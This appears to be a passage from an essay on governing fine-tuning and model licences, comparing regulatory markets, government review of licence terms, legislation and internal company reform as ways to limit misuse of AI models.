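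In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. For fine-tuning, the government might set the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers from a tuned model, and the regulators would compete to develop good tests for it. This would combine a company's speed and expertise with goals chosen by a public body. Companies could pick the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate, and this is a reason to examine who would set the targets.

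A government could also review the terms. Henderson and Lemley report that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised the possibility of requiring official approval of a model's licence before its maker released the weights. Reviewers could strike clauses that protect only the maker's market and ask for a guardrail clause where one was missing. Approval wouldn't make a licence easier to enforce against Developer C, who works unseen at home.

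Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to separate good uses of AI from bad ones by statute, rather than by "private fiat." They accept that model makers would then have fewer tools against misuse. A statute addresses the first premise better than the other workable remedies because voters have some say in it, and it removes the excuse that the alternative is no rule. It would do less for developers abroad, who don't vote for the legislature, and could take years to pass.

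Klonick would start with changes inside the companies and turn to legislation only if those failed. That approach is sensible for dealing with wrongly rejected training files, because a supplier could begin sending better explanations within weeks and has some reason to keep honest customers. It is less promising for bans on building competing models, which suppliers have a strong commercial reason to keep.
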